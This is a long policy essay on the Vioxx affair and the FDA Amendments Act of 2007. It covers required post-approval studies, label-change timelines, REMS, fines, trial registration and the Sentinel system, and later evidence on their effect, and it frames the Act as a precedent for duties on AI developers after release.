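# The FDA Amendments Act of 2007, passed after Vioxx, as a precedent for duties on AI developers after release

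## 1999 to 2004: how Vioxx stayed on the market and what its withdrawal revealed

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (the 2007 Act) gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that approves drugs for sale, more power over drugs already on the market. Congress passed it three years after the drug company Merck withdrew Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attack and stroke and that about 20 million people had reportedly taken. The Act is relevant to AI policy because AI developers, like drug companies, release products after limited tests and learn of some harms only once the products are widely used. How good a precedent it is depends especially on how much of the Vioxx failure came from a lack of knowledge about the drug's risks and how much from the FDA's lack of power to act on them.

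### What approval tests, and what it leaves out

Premarket approval means that nobody may sell a drug until its maker has shown the FDA that it is safe and effective for a stated use. No drug is harmless, so the FDA considers a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its known risks for the intended patients. In *FDA's Drug Approval Process* (2005), the record of a Senate HELP Committee hearing, FDA officials described the evidence they ask for. Phase I trials test for acute side effects and tolerable doses, often in healthy volunteers. Phase II trials test for early signs of benefit and short-term risk, usually in several hundred patients. Phase III trials are larger and supply most of the information in the label, the official prescribing information.

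Such trials miss some harms even when a company runs them honestly. A trial of 5,000 patients will more likely than not miss a harm that strikes one in 10,000, and a six-month trial cannot detect one that takes 18 months to develop. The people in trials are also seldom the people who will take the drug. David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, compared trial participants to the stamp on an envelope, where the envelope is everyone who gets the drug once it is on sale. He said this at a Senate Finance Committee hearing on 18 November 2004, where the main parties to the affair gave their accounts. The committee published the transcript as *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005).

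The FDA had less power over a company once its drug was on sale. Companies had to pass on reports of side effects, but Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told the Senate HELP Committee that the agency could neither order a company to run another trial nor dictate the wording of a label. There were narrow exceptions. Under accelerated approval, the FDA approved a drug for a serious illness on early signs of benefit, on condition that the company later confirmed them. A 2003 law also let the agency require studies in children, which a company could defer until after approval. Otherwise, the FDA relied on postmarketing commitments, which were studies that companies promised but were not legally required to carry out. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, cited reports that companies started only about 40 percent of them. The agency could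 also seek a drug's removal through a legal process that Kweder called "convoluted", though she added that companies usually complied when asked. The FDA had very few options between persuasion and removal, and the 2007 Act later filled much of that gap by giving it the power to order studies and label changes.

### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

Older painkillers such as naproxen and ibuprofen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, but blocking COX-1 weakens the stomach's lining, which can lead to ulcers and bleeding. Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, gave the senators an estimate that these complications killed some 15,000 Americans a year. Vioxx (generic name rofecoxib) blocked COX-2 and had little effect on COX-1, so in principle it could relieve pain without causing the bleeding.

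The same selectivity was a reason to worry about the heart. Drugs that block COX-1 make blood platelets less sticky, which is how aspirin helps prevent heart attacks. According to Psaty, Merck's scientists knew by April 1998 that Vioxx lacked this effect and also disabled one of the blood vessels' main defences against clumping platelets. Merck staff had discussed a possible difference in heart disease in internal memos as early as 1996. Gilmartin replied that those discussions reflected a belief that the older drugs protected the heart, and that nobody then had even a theory that Vioxx might harm it.

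The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 after a six-month priority review. Its medical reviewer had noted a "theoretical concern" about clots and wrote that only a larger database could settle it. Kweder defended the agency by saying that Merck had supplied data on 5,000 patients, an unusually large number, and that the agency had searched the data for heart problems and found no signal. Graham told the senators that one Merck study from before approval, number 090, had found a nearly sevenfold increase in heart attacks at a low dose.

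The larger database came from VIGOR, a trial that Merck ran to prove the drug's benefit to the stomach. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of the drug class, reports that 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either 50 mg of Vioxx once a day or 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. The Vioxx dose was double the usual one, on the reasoning that if 50 mg spared the stomach, smaller doses would too. Serious stomach events were about half as common in the Vioxx group. But 0.5 percent of that group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of the naproxen group, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, a later reconstruction of the case.

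A trial that compares two active drugs yields only a ratio, so either Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, or both. Merck settled on naproxen, citing a laboratory finding that the drug, taken twice a day, acts on platelets much as aspirin does, and two trials in patients with Alzheimer's disease or memory impairment in which Vioxx did no worse than placebo. Those placebo comparisons were real evidence, and Kweder confirmed that the FDA had seen no heart risk in them either. But for protection alone to produce a fivefold ratio, naproxen would have to prevent four heart attacks in every five, and aspirin itself prevents perhaps a third at best, as Gurkipal Singh of Stanford University told the senators. Varas-Lorenzo, Riera-Guardia and colleagues (2013), in *Myocardial infarction and individual nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs meta-analysis of observational studies*,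 later pooled results from 18 study populations and found that naproxen had roughly no effect on heart attack risk, which was 1.06 times that of non-users, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.94 to 1.20.

The published count of heart attacks was also disputed. In December 2005 the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the VIGOR results five years earlier, said the article had left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group. Including them raised that group's count from 17 to 20, against 4 in the comparison group. The researchers replied that all three occurred after a cut-off date chosen in advance. The editors objected that the cut-off for heart events was earlier than the one for stomach events, and that nobody had told them. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a paper on ghostwriting in medicine, the 2003 article on another Merck trial, ADVANTAGE,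 left out the deaths of some participants.

### Fourteen months over a label

Merck gave the VIGOR results to the FDA in June 2000, and a committee of outside advisers discussed them in February 2001. Negotiations over the label began that month and lasted until April 2002, KFF Health News reported in *FDA Asks Congress for More Authority Over Prescription Drug Warning Labels*. Such talks normally took a few months at most. Kweder told the Senate HELP Committee that Merck had rejected many of the FDA's proposals and that the FDA had rejected most of Merck's.

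The FDA's lack of authority explains only part of the delay. Kweder and Gilmartin both said that the agency was also collecting more data from Merck during the talks. FDA officials also disagreed about whether the agency needed more power. Kweder thought a stronger ability to require label changes "would be very helpful". Two days later Janet Woodcock, who outranked her, testified that the agency needed no new authority, according to California Healthline's *Top FDA Official Testifies That Agency Requires No New Authority*.

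The eventual label change placed the heart risk under "Precautions" rather than the more prominent "Warnings", a distinction that Kweder considered of little practical use. Graham said the change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose. He would have preferred a boxed warning, the most prominent kind a US label can carry, partly because he believed it would have stopped advertising aimed at patients. Merck spent $160 million on such advertising, and sales of Vioxx reached $2.5 billion in 2003. During the label negotiations, the company issued a press release whose headline claimed a "favorable cardiovascular safety profile". The FDA called the claim "simply incomprehensible" in a warning letter but, by Gilmartin's account, did not require Merck to correct the release itself.

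### APPROVe and the arithmetic of a common harm

APPROVe, the trial that led to Vioxx's withdrawal, was designed to test whether the drug could prevent bowel polyps, not to study its effects on the heart. Merck had begun it in February 2000, a month before VIGOR's results came in. Kweder credited the outcome to the FDA's vigilance "in requiring" long-term trials, which conflicts with her later testimony that the agency could not require them. Merck did draw up a plan, in discussion with the FDA, to analyse heart events in APPROVe and two other placebo-controlled trials.

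The trial randomly assigned 1,287 patients to 25 mg of Vioxx a day and 1,299 to placebo, according to its published report, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib*. On 23 September 2004, eight weeks before the trial's planned end, its outside safety board told Merck that the Vioxx group was having more heart attacks and strokes. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September. Gilmartin said that the company could have kept it on sale with a new label. He also said that the two groups' rates had diverged only after 18 months, so a shorter trial would have missed the difference. Singh disputed the inference that Vioxx was safe for the first 18 months, because in VIGOR, which used twice the dose, the extra risk had begun to show at about six weeks.

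The rates explain why five years of ordinary use had not exposed the problem. A patient-year is one person followed for one year. The Vioxx group had 46 confirmed events (heart attacks, strokes and other clots) in 3,059 patient-years, or 1.50 per 100. The placebo group had 26 in 3,327, or 0.78 per 100. The difference is

1.50 − 0.78 = 0.72 extra events per 100 patient-years = 7,200 per million patient-years.

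About two million people were taking Vioxx when Merck withdrew it. If all of them had faced the trial's average risk for a year, which is a simplification, the drug would have caused over 14,000 events.

A doctor with 20 patients taking Vioxx all year round would see about one such event among them every three years, compared with about one every six years if they were not taking it. That is roughly one extra event every seven years, and Vioxx was on sale for little more than five. Nothing about the extra event would show that the drug had caused it.

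Spontaneous reports, the FDA's main source of information about drugs on sale, cannot show that a drug has doubled the rate of a common illness. These are reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies, and the agency was receiving about 400,000 a year. When a diabetic's liver suddenly fails, the doctor looks for a cause and thinks of the new pills, and liver failure is so rare that a few dozen reports can be enough to raise the alarm. But when a 65-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack, there are many other plausible causes, so the doctor has no reason to write to the FDA. Even if some doctors do write, their reports don't include how many people took the drug, so nobody can calculate a rate or tell whether it is higher than it should be. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, a British study of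 Vioxx, also cites an estimate that more than 90 percent of serious drug reactions go unreported. Detecting an increase in a common illness requires counting cases among both users and similar non-users and comparing the rates.

### Graham's study and the charge against the FDA

Graham had set out to make that comparison after VIGOR. Working with the health plan Kaiser Permanente in California, he and his colleagues searched the records of 1.39 million patients, including 26,748 who took Vioxx and 40,405 who took its rival Celebrex, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. In a nested case-control study, they matched patients who had suffered a heart attack or sudden cardiac death with similar patients who had not, and compared the odds that each group had been using a given drug. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November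 18, 2004*, Graham put the risk at 3.7 times that of Celebrex for high-dose Vioxx and 1.5 times for low-dose Vioxx.

Studies of medical records can mislead because doctors do not choose drugs at random. Graham's team had data on 23 risk factors for heart attack but none on obesity. Gilmartin reminded the senators that years of such studies had suggested hormone replacement therapy was good for the heart until trials showed the opposite. He also said that Graham's work had played no part in the withdrawal. Kweder accepted that the study confirmed VIGOR at the high dose, but noted that it found about the same risk for low-dose Vioxx as for naproxen and diclofenac, another old painkiller. That is a fair objection to the figure of 1.5 taken alone, but APPROVe, a randomised trial at 25 mg, had by then shown that Vioxx nearly doubled risk.

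Graham's estimates of the harm varied fivefold depending on which study's risks he used. His own study gave nearly 28,000 excess cases of heart attack and sudden cardiac death in the United States. Using the risks found in VIGOR and APPROVe, he got 88,000 to 139,000, and he thought that 30 to 40 percent of those people had probably died. Kweder objected that these were "not real deaths" but the output of a model, and that equal numbers had died in VIGOR's two groups. *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction*, a later review, likewise reports that the excess in VIGOR was in nonfatal heart attacks, but adds that there were too few events to conclude much from this. Gilmartin called all such estimates speculation and declined to offer one of Merck's own. It seems reasonable to think that Vioxx caused tens of thousands of extra heart attacks, but the number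 of deaths is much less certain.

Graham spent much of his testimony on how the FDA had treated his findings. In August 2004 he drafted a conference poster that concluded doctors should not prescribe the high dose. He said managers pressed him to change this conclusion and threatened to stop him from presenting the poster. The director of the Office of New Drugs suggested by email that he change it because the FDA was "not contemplating" such a warning. Graham softened the wording. A senior manager called the study "a scientific rumor" on 22 September, and Merck withdrew Vioxx eight days later.

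Graham traced this conduct to the way the FDA had arranged its offices. The Office of New Drugs approved drugs and also decided whether to act against them later, so it had to judge its own earlier decisions. He called this an "inherent conflict of interest." The Office of Drug Safety, where he worked, could only advise. He concluded that the FDA "as currently configured, is incapable of protecting America against another Vioxx."

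Graham also objected to the FDA's standard of proof. Before approval, the agency requires roughly 95 percent certainty that a drug works, which protects patients. He argued that requiring the same certainty of harm after approval protected the drug instead. His statistics were loose, since a significance test does not give the probability that a drug is dangerous, but the asymmetry he described is real. When evidence is limited, whoever bears the burden of proof loses, and evidence of harm after approval was usually limited because the FDA could not order the studies that would have provided more.

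Kweder replied for the FDA that this was "not the FDA I know", that scientists always disagree, and that the system worked very well, though under questioning she conceded that an independent safety office was worth a careful look. Steven Galson, then head of the FDA's drug centre, dismissed Graham's research as "junk science". He also contacted editors at *The Lancet*, which was considering the study, and *USA Today* reported this as an attempt to discredit the research. Both episodes appear in *FDA's Drug Safety System Fails to Protect Public*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

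A senator asked Graham which other drugs worried him, and he named five. Kweder said the same day that she had no reason to think those five were more concerning than any others.

| Drug and use | Graham's worry in 2004 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Meridia, weight loss | Raised blood pressure and stroke, in patients who rarely took it long enough to benefit | Its maker withdrew it in 2010, after a trial found more heart attacks and strokes |
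| Crestor, cholesterol | Kidney failure and severe muscle injury | Stayed on sale and became one of the most widely used drugs of its kind |
| Accutane, severe acne | Birth defects | From 2006 the FDA restricted it to registered patients, prescribers and pharmacies; the brand left the US market in 2009, but generic versions remained |
| Bextra, arthritis pain | A heart risk like that of Vioxx | Its maker withdrew it in 2005 |
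| Serevent, asthma | Deaths from asthma | Stayed on sale; in 2010 the FDA advised against using it for asthma without a second, controlling medicine |

Bextra was withdrawn first, after trials in heart surgery patients found more heart attacks on it and a closely related drug than on placebo, as *Review of the cardiovascular safety of COXIBs compared to NSAIDS* recounts. Graham told the senators that he had first recommended restricted distribution for Accutane more than a decade earlier, and it was introduced within two years of the hearing. He appears to have been too pessimistic about Crestor.

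## 2005 to 2007: how the scandal became a law, and what the law ordered

After the 2004 hearings on Vioxx, Congress took until 2007 to pass a law. In 2005 Charles Grassley, who had chaired the Senate Finance Committee's hearing, introduced a bill to set up a separate FDA centre for drugs already on sale, much as Graham had wanted, but the bill never came to a vote. The 2007 Act had a different design and passed as part of a bill that Congress could hardly reject.

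### What two reviews of the FDA recommended

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published the first review, *Drug Safety* (2006), in March of that year. Its auditors found that the FDA had no clear process for deciding what to do about a drug after approval, and no criteria for which action to take or when, according to the trade outlet Healio (2006). They suggested that Congress consider letting the FDA require studies. But that power would not supply the missing criteria, and without them the agency might not act any sooner. A year later, the GAO testified about the same problem in *Drug Safety* (2007), focusing on relations between the FDA office that approves drugs and the one that monitors their safety.

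The FDA had asked for the second review. The Institute of Medicine, a body of independent experts that advised the government on health, released it in September 2006 and published it as a book, *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007). The institute's committee found that the FDA was short of money and scientific staff, that the culture in its drug centre functioned poorly, and that its legal powers were unclear and insufficient, especially for enforcement. It also faulted both the FDA and the industry for failing to tell the public about safety concerns promptly. The committee did not try to establish whether a drug safety crisis existed, and it did not investigate in depth how anyone had handled particular drugs.

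The committee's central idea was a "lifecycle" approach, in which the FDA would keep reassessing a drug's benefits and risks for as long as people took it, and would have strong powers both before and after approval. Of the committee's 25 recommendations, 14 were for the FDA. According to FDA's *Changing the Future of Drug Safety* (2009), the agency replied in January 2007 that it substantially agreed with most of them. Many of the others needed legislation. The enacted text, U.S. Congress' *110th Congress Public Law 85*, shows which of the main recommendations Congress accepted.

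| The committee's advice | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| Let the FDA require studies, label changes and limits on distribution, with fines for disobedience | Enacted |
| Make companies register trials and post summary results | Enacted, but left results for drugs that never win approval to a later regulation |
| Create a committee to advise on communication with patients | Enacted |
| Give the safety office joint authority with the approving office over action after approval | Weakened: the FDA must consult both offices about risk plans |
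| Mark new drugs with a symbol, normally for two years, and restrict advertising to consumers in that time | Weakened: asked for a report that could consider a symbol, and let the FDA review television advertisements |
| Pay for the new safety work from taxes rather than company fees | Weakened: authorised money from both |
| Appoint the FDA's commissioner for a fixed six-year term | Dropped |

Congress was more willing to give the FDA power over companies than to reorganise the FDA. Only officials senior enough to approve drugs could decide whether to require studies or label changes, so the people Graham had accused of judging their own earlier decisions kept the final say. Congress also limited the FDA's power over television advertisements. The agency could recommend changes, but it could require only the disclosure of a serious risk or the date of approval, and only if the advertisement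 would otherwise mislead. A company that ran a false or misleading advertisement for consumers faced a fine of up to $250,000, rising to $500,000 for each further violation within three years, but Merck had spent far more than either amount on advertising Vioxx.

### Avandia and the September deadline

Since 1992 drug companies had paid the FDA fees for reviewing their applications, and in return the agency had accepted deadlines for its decisions. By 2006 the fees covered more than half of the drug centre's budget. The Institute of Medicine's committee thought the arrangement put too much weight on speed. It also gave reformers an opportunity, because the law authorising the fees had to be renewed every five years and would next expire on 30 September 2007. Neither Congress nor the industry wanted drug reviews to stall, so safety provisions attached to the renewal had a much better chance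 of passing than a separate bill like Grassley's.

Part of the law's text already existed in a bill containing binding risk plans, which Senators Mike Enzi and Edward Kennedy had introduced in August 2006, a few weeks before the Institute of Medicine's committee reported. The Senate passed a combined fee and safety bill on 9 May 2007, by 93 votes to 1.

Twelve days later a second drug scandal broke. Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski, of the Cleveland Clinic, pooled 42 trials of the diabetes drug Avandia and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43 percent higher among patients who took it. The estimate was imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3 to 98 percent, but like Vioxx, Avandia was widely used to treat a common illness. Nissen and Wolski could do the analysis largely because Avandia's maker, GlaxoSmithKline, had put its trial results online after settling a lawsuit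 over a different drug. Their study was a practical argument for making every company publish its results.

The Senate had already voted on its bill, so Avandia was not the reason the bill existed, but it probably made the safety provisions harder to remove. The House passed its own version in July, and the final bill was based on both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (P.L. 110-85)* (2010). The Congressional Record's *Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007* (2007) shows that Representative John Dingell moved on 19 September to pass the final bill under suspension of the rules, a procedure that limits debate, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. The House approved the bill that day by 405 votes to 7, the Senate agreed the next day, and President George W. Bush signed it on 27 September, three days before the fees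 would have lapsed.

### The laws of 1938 and 1962

Two earlier disasters had also led to drug laws. In the autumn of 1937, about 100 Americans, many of them children, died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine whose maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous liquid without testing the mixture for safety. A bill to strengthen the drug laws had been before Congress since 1933. After the deaths, legislators added a requirement that companies give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, and the bill became law in June 1938.

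In 1962 the disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the US market. When newspapers reported this in July 1962, Congress revived a bill by Senator Estes Kefauver that grew out of hearings on drug prices, and passed it within three months. Its best-known rule required companies to prove that their drugs work. That had little to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. The scandal gave Kefauver the votes for a reform he had designed for other reasons.

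The Vioxx affair likewise did more to draw attention to drug safety than to determine the law's design. It prompted the reviews, but specialists then spent two years working out what the FDA needed. They could build on existing practices, such as the voluntary risk plans the FDA agreed with some companies and a public website that listed clinical trials. The affair also did not produce a bill that Congress had to pass.

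Congress does not always need such a bill, since it acted without one in 1938 and 1962. It took less than a year each time, but three years after Vioxx. One reason may be that the earlier victims were easy to identify, whereas nobody could say which of the heart attacks among Vioxx users the drug had caused. An expiring law may matter more when a scandal's victims are hard to identify.

### Required studies

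Most of the new powers took effect on 25 March 2008. Congress wrote them into the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US drug law, and it is that law's section numbers that lawyers usually cite. Section 505(o)(3) lets the FDA order a company to run a study or trial after approval, for any of three purposes:

- to assess a known serious risk of the drug
- to assess signals of a serious risk
- to identify an unexpected serious risk when the available data suggest that one may exist.

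A risk is "serious" if it is a risk of death, hospitalisation, lasting incapacity, a birth defect or something comparable. The evidence used to justify a study may come from chemically or pharmacologically related drugs, so a problem with one painkiller can justify a study of a related competitor.

Before ordering a study, the FDA must also find that side-effect reports and its own searches of health records will not answer the question. Before ordering a clinical trial, in which researchers assign the treatment, it must find that a less demanding study will not answer it either. If the drug is already on sale, the agency also needs "new safety information", which can include a new analysis of old data. The company then has to propose a timetable and report on its progress. A company that misses the timetable breaks the law unless it shows good cause, and the FDA decides what counts as good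 cause.

Vioxx would have met these conditions. After the VIGOR trial, the FDA discussed with Merck a trial designed to measure the drug's effect on the heart. Merck raised ethical and logistical objections and offered to monitor heart problems in APPROVe instead (Gilhooley 2007, *Vioxx's History and the Need for Better Procedures and Better Testing*). Under the 2007 Act, the agency could have ordered the trial after explaining why a study of medical records, like Graham's, was not enough. It had good grounds, because in 2005 its advisers generally agreed that such studies could not settle whether drugs of this class modestly increased heart risk, except perhaps for high-dose Vioxx.

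### Label changes

Before 2007, if a company refused to change a label, the FDA could start proceedings to withdraw the drug or ask the Justice Department to go to court. Withdrawal required a formal hearing before an administrative judge. Gilhooley, a former FDA lawyer, noted that the agency had taken 30 years to remove ineffective drugs approved before 1962, partly because of such hearings. For safety labelling changes, section 505(o)(4) replaced these procedures with a timetable.

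| Step | Time allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA tells the company about new safety information that it believes belongs in the label | None set | 0 |
| The company proposes new wording, or explains why the label should stay as it is | 30 days | 30 |
| If the FDA disagrees, the two sides negotiate | 30 days, unless the FDA extends them | 60 |
| The FDA may order the change it considers appropriate | 15 days | 75 |
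| The company submits the new label, unless it has appealed within 5 days of the order | 15 days | 90 |

The FDA can shorten these periods to protect public health. Even at the normal pace, it can issue an order within 75 days, whereas the negotiations over Vioxx lasted 14 months. Steven Galson of the FDA said of that delay, "We're not proud of how long that took."

The comparison somewhat overstates how much faster the new system is, because the clock starts only when the FDA notifies the company. Merck had given the FDA the VIGOR results about eight months before the label talks began, and the timetable would not have shortened that wait. The agency can also extend the talks, and might well have done so while it was collecting more data from Merck. Congress left the appeal procedure to the FDA and set no time limit for deciding an appeal. Gilhooley asked whether a company could dispute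 the warning again at a later hearing on a fine. Still, a company could no longer block a warning simply by continuing to disagree about its wording.

### Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies

Section 505-1 lets the FDA require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a binding plan for a drug whose benefits outweigh its risks only if doctors and patients take particular precautions. The agency can require a REMS at approval, or later if new safety information shows the need. When the FDA requires one after approval, the company normally has 120 days to propose a plan.

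The mildest elements are a leaflet for patients and a programme of letters and other information for doctors. The strictest, called "elements to assure safe use", can require:

- special training or certification for prescribers
- certification for pharmacies and others who dispense the drug
- dispensing only in certain places, such as hospitals
- proof of safe conditions before each patient gets the drug, such as a laboratory test
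- monitoring of each patient
- enrolment of each patient in a registry.

The FDA may impose these only for a specific serious risk listed on the label, and only if it would otherwise have to refuse or withdraw the drug. If the drug is already on sale without them, it must also find that milder elements would not be enough.

Congress worried that such restrictions would keep drugs from people who needed them, so the law requires the restrictions to be proportionate to the risk and not unduly burden patients' access, particularly for those with life-threatening illnesses or in rural areas. As far as practicable, they must resemble the restrictions on similar drugs and fit existing systems for distributing medicines. A company may not use them to block or delay a generic copy.

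The company has to assess three times whether its plan is working: within 18 months of the FDA approving the plan, within three years, and in the seventh year. The FDA can ask for more frequent assessments, or end them after three years if the company is managing the risks adequately.

A REMS works best when someone can check for the danger in advance. A pharmacist can ask for a negative pregnancy test before dispensing a drug that causes birth defects. No test would have shown which Vioxx users were about to have a heart attack, and certifying the doctors of some two million patients would have been very burdensome. Required studies and faster label changes address the Vioxx problem more directly.

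### Fines for companies that disobey

The same civil penalties apply to required studies, label changes and REMS. A company can be fined up to $250,000 for each violation, with a maximum of $1 million for all the violations in one proceeding. If it persists after a written notice, the fine is $250,000 for the first 30 days and doubles every 30 days, up to $1 million per period and $10 million in total. After eleven such periods the company would owe

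$0.25 million + $0.5 million + (9 × $1 million) = $9.75 million,

so it would reach the maximum in the twelfth, after about eleven months.

Vioxx's sales in 2003 were $2.5 billion, or nearly $7 million a day, so the largest possible fine would have equalled about a day and a half of sales. The more serious threat is a ban on shipping a drug while the company is violating an order about a study or label, or failing to comply with a REMS. But the FDA may be reluctant to enforce the ban when patients depend on the drug. Its old power to seek withdrawal had the same weakness.

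### Trial registration and results

Section 801 covers what companies and researchers tell the public about controlled trials of FDA-regulated drugs, except phase I trials, and about many trials of medical devices. The responsible party is the trial's sponsor, usually a company or university, or a lead researcher the sponsor designates.

That party must register the trial on a public website within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, listing its design, its expected completion date and the outcomes it will measure. Later changes to the outcomes must stay visible beside the original entry, so that readers can see whether a sponsor has changed its criteria for success.

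For an approved drug, the results are due within a year of the completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the main outcome. They include tables of the participants and outcomes, and a statement of whether any agreement stops the lead researcher from discussing the findings. Congress told the FDA's parent department to issue a regulation adding serious side effects to the reported results, and specified tables that would become compulsory if the department failed to do so within two years.

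The sponsor of a trial completed before a drug's first approval can wait until 30 days after that approval to post the results. A manufacturer seeking approval for a new use of its drug can delay posting results for up to two years.

The penalty is up to $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding. If the responsible party does not correct them within 30 days of a formal notice, it can owe up to $10,000 a day. The website must also carry a public notice of the violation, and federal health agencies must withhold remaining grant money from researchers who have not reported. The daily fines could eventually total more than the $10 million limit for disobeying a safety order, but only if the government sends the notice that starts the 30 days.

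Registration would have made it harder to leave an embarrassing Vioxx trial unpublished. But it might not have exposed the three heart attacks missing from the VIGOR article, because a sponsor that stops counting heart problems on a chosen date could use the same date in its registry tables.

### Sentinel

Section 905 addressed the difficulty of detecting an increase in a common illness. It required the FDA to develop, within two years, methods for linking and analysing health records from many sources, and to set up a working system within another year. The sources were to include Medicare (the federal insurance programme for older Americans), the veterans' health service, private insurers' claims and pharmacy purchases. The FDA called the resulting project Sentinel.

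Congress set goals of covering the records of 25 million patients by 1 July 2010 and 100 million by 1 July 2012. The second goal was about 72 times the 1.39 million patients whose records Graham's study had used. More records would make estimates more precise and reveal rarer harms, but they would not remove the bias that studies of medical records are prone to.

The Act authorised $25 million a year for this work from 2008 to 2012, on top of money from company fees. The duty falls on the FDA, so there is no civil penalty for missing the targets.

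### Lawsuits after the Act

Companies also faced lawsuits. In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the US lawsuits over Vioxx, 485 times the maximum fine of $10 million for disobeying an FDA safety order. Many such cases rest on state law, under which patients can claim that a company failed to warn them of a danger. Once the FDA could order label changes, companies could argue more strongly that the label was the agency's responsibility.

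Congress guarded against this in section 505(o)(4)(I), which preserves a company's existing duty to keep its label up to date. The clause refers to a regulation that lets companies strengthen a warning before the FDA approves the change.

The Supreme Court relied partly on that clause in *Wyeth v. Levine*, decided 6 to 3 in March 2009. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, had lost part of her arm to gangrene after an injection of Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan, and a jury found the label's warning inadequate. Wyeth argued that state law could not require a different label because the FDA had approved the existing one.

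The majority held that the company was responsible for its label at all times and could have strengthened the warning itself. A company could defeat such a claim only with clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning. The majority also thought that lawsuits could uncover dangers that the agency lacked the resources to find. The dissenters objected that juries see only the injured patient, while the FDA must also consider everyone the drug helps.

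In 2011, however, the Court barred patients from bringing similar claims against makers of generic drugs, because those companies must copy the brand-name label and cannot strengthen it on their own.

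## 2008 to 2026: what the new powers achieved

Congress hoped the 2007 Act would make the FDA respond sooner when a drug on sale proved dangerous. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026) tested this on all 560 new drugs the agency approved from 2001 to 2019. They compared drugs approved before and after 25 March 2008, when most of the new powers took effect, and followed them until the end of 2024. For each drug they looked for the first safety action: a withdrawal for safety reasons, an added boxed warning or a public safety communication from the FDA. They found one for 130 drugs (23 percent).

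### Time to the first safety action

The main comparison divided the time later drugs took to reach their first action by the time earlier drugs took. After adjusting for the kind of drug and its route to approval, the researchers estimated a ratio of 0.40, meaning that later drugs took 40 percent as long. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 1.07, so the data were consistent with anything from an 85 percent reduction to a 7 percent increase. The result fell just short of statistical significance, so it is weak evidence that the FDA acted sooner, but it does not show that the Act had no effect.

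Among drugs that had an action within five years of approval, the median wait fell from 3.1 years to 1.8, a significant difference. The two findings are compatible because the second excludes the 79 percent of the earlier group and 86 percent of the later one that had no action in their first five years. Combining those shares with the published medians and quartiles gives a rough picture of all the drugs in both groups.

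| Share of each group that had had a first action | 164 earlier drugs | 396 later drugs |
|---|---|---|
| When a quarter of the five-year actions had happened | 5.2% by 2.0 years | 3.6% by 1.3 years |
| When half had happened | 10.4% by 3.1 years | 7.2% by 1.8 years |
| When three quarters had happened | 15.5% by 4.2 years | 10.8% by 2.5 years |
| After five years | 20.7% | 14.4% |

The FDA had acted on about 11 percent of the later drugs within two and a half years, while it took more than three years to reach that share of the earlier drugs. But in the second half of the five years, it took a first action on fewer than 4 percent of the later drugs, compared with at least 10 percent of the earlier ones. A single time ratio describes this pattern poorly because it assumes that every wait changed by the same factor.

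The drop in late actions may mean that the FDA found problems sooner, that the drugs were safer, or that the agency missed more harms. A count of actions also does not measure how many patients avoided injury.

A before-and-after comparison also cannot show that the Act caused the change. The researchers acknowledged this, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*. They thought the new deadlines for label changes might explain the earlier actions, but drug approval was changing too. The FDA gained a new fast route for promising drugs, called breakthrough therapy designation, and drugs with this designation had much earlier safety actions than others. Drugs for rare diseases had much later ones, probably because few patients took them. Statistical adjustment can account for these differences, but not for the Vioxx affair itself, which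 might have made the FDA act faster even without a new law.

The two groups also overlapped, which could hide a benefit of the law. The FDA could use its new powers on drugs it had already approved, so a drug approved in 2006 counted as an earlier drug but spent most of its first five years under the new law.

### Required studies

On 30 September 2024, companies had 1,636 open requirements to study drugs after approval, and 1,147 of these (70 percent) were on schedule. But more than half of the 1,147 were studies not yet due to start, which the FDA counts as on schedule. The figures come from the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* for fiscal 2024, which the agency announced in April 2026.

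The safety studies ordered under the 2007 Act did slightly better, with 667 of 885 on schedule, or 75 percent. Half of those 667 had not started. Without them, the share on schedule falls to

(667 − 334) ÷ (885 − 334) = 333 ÷ 551 = 60 percent.

A list of open studies also over-represents slow ones, because finished studies drop off it. The table therefore tracks all the studies ordered in fiscal 2018, along with the voluntary commitments that companies made that year.

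| Status on 30 September 2024 | 316 requirements | 100 commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | 35% | 69% |
| Released: the FDA no longer expects the study | 20% | 13% |
| Final report with the FDA | 6% | 6% |
| Under way on time, or not yet due to start | 15% | 2% |
| Delayed | 24% | 10% |

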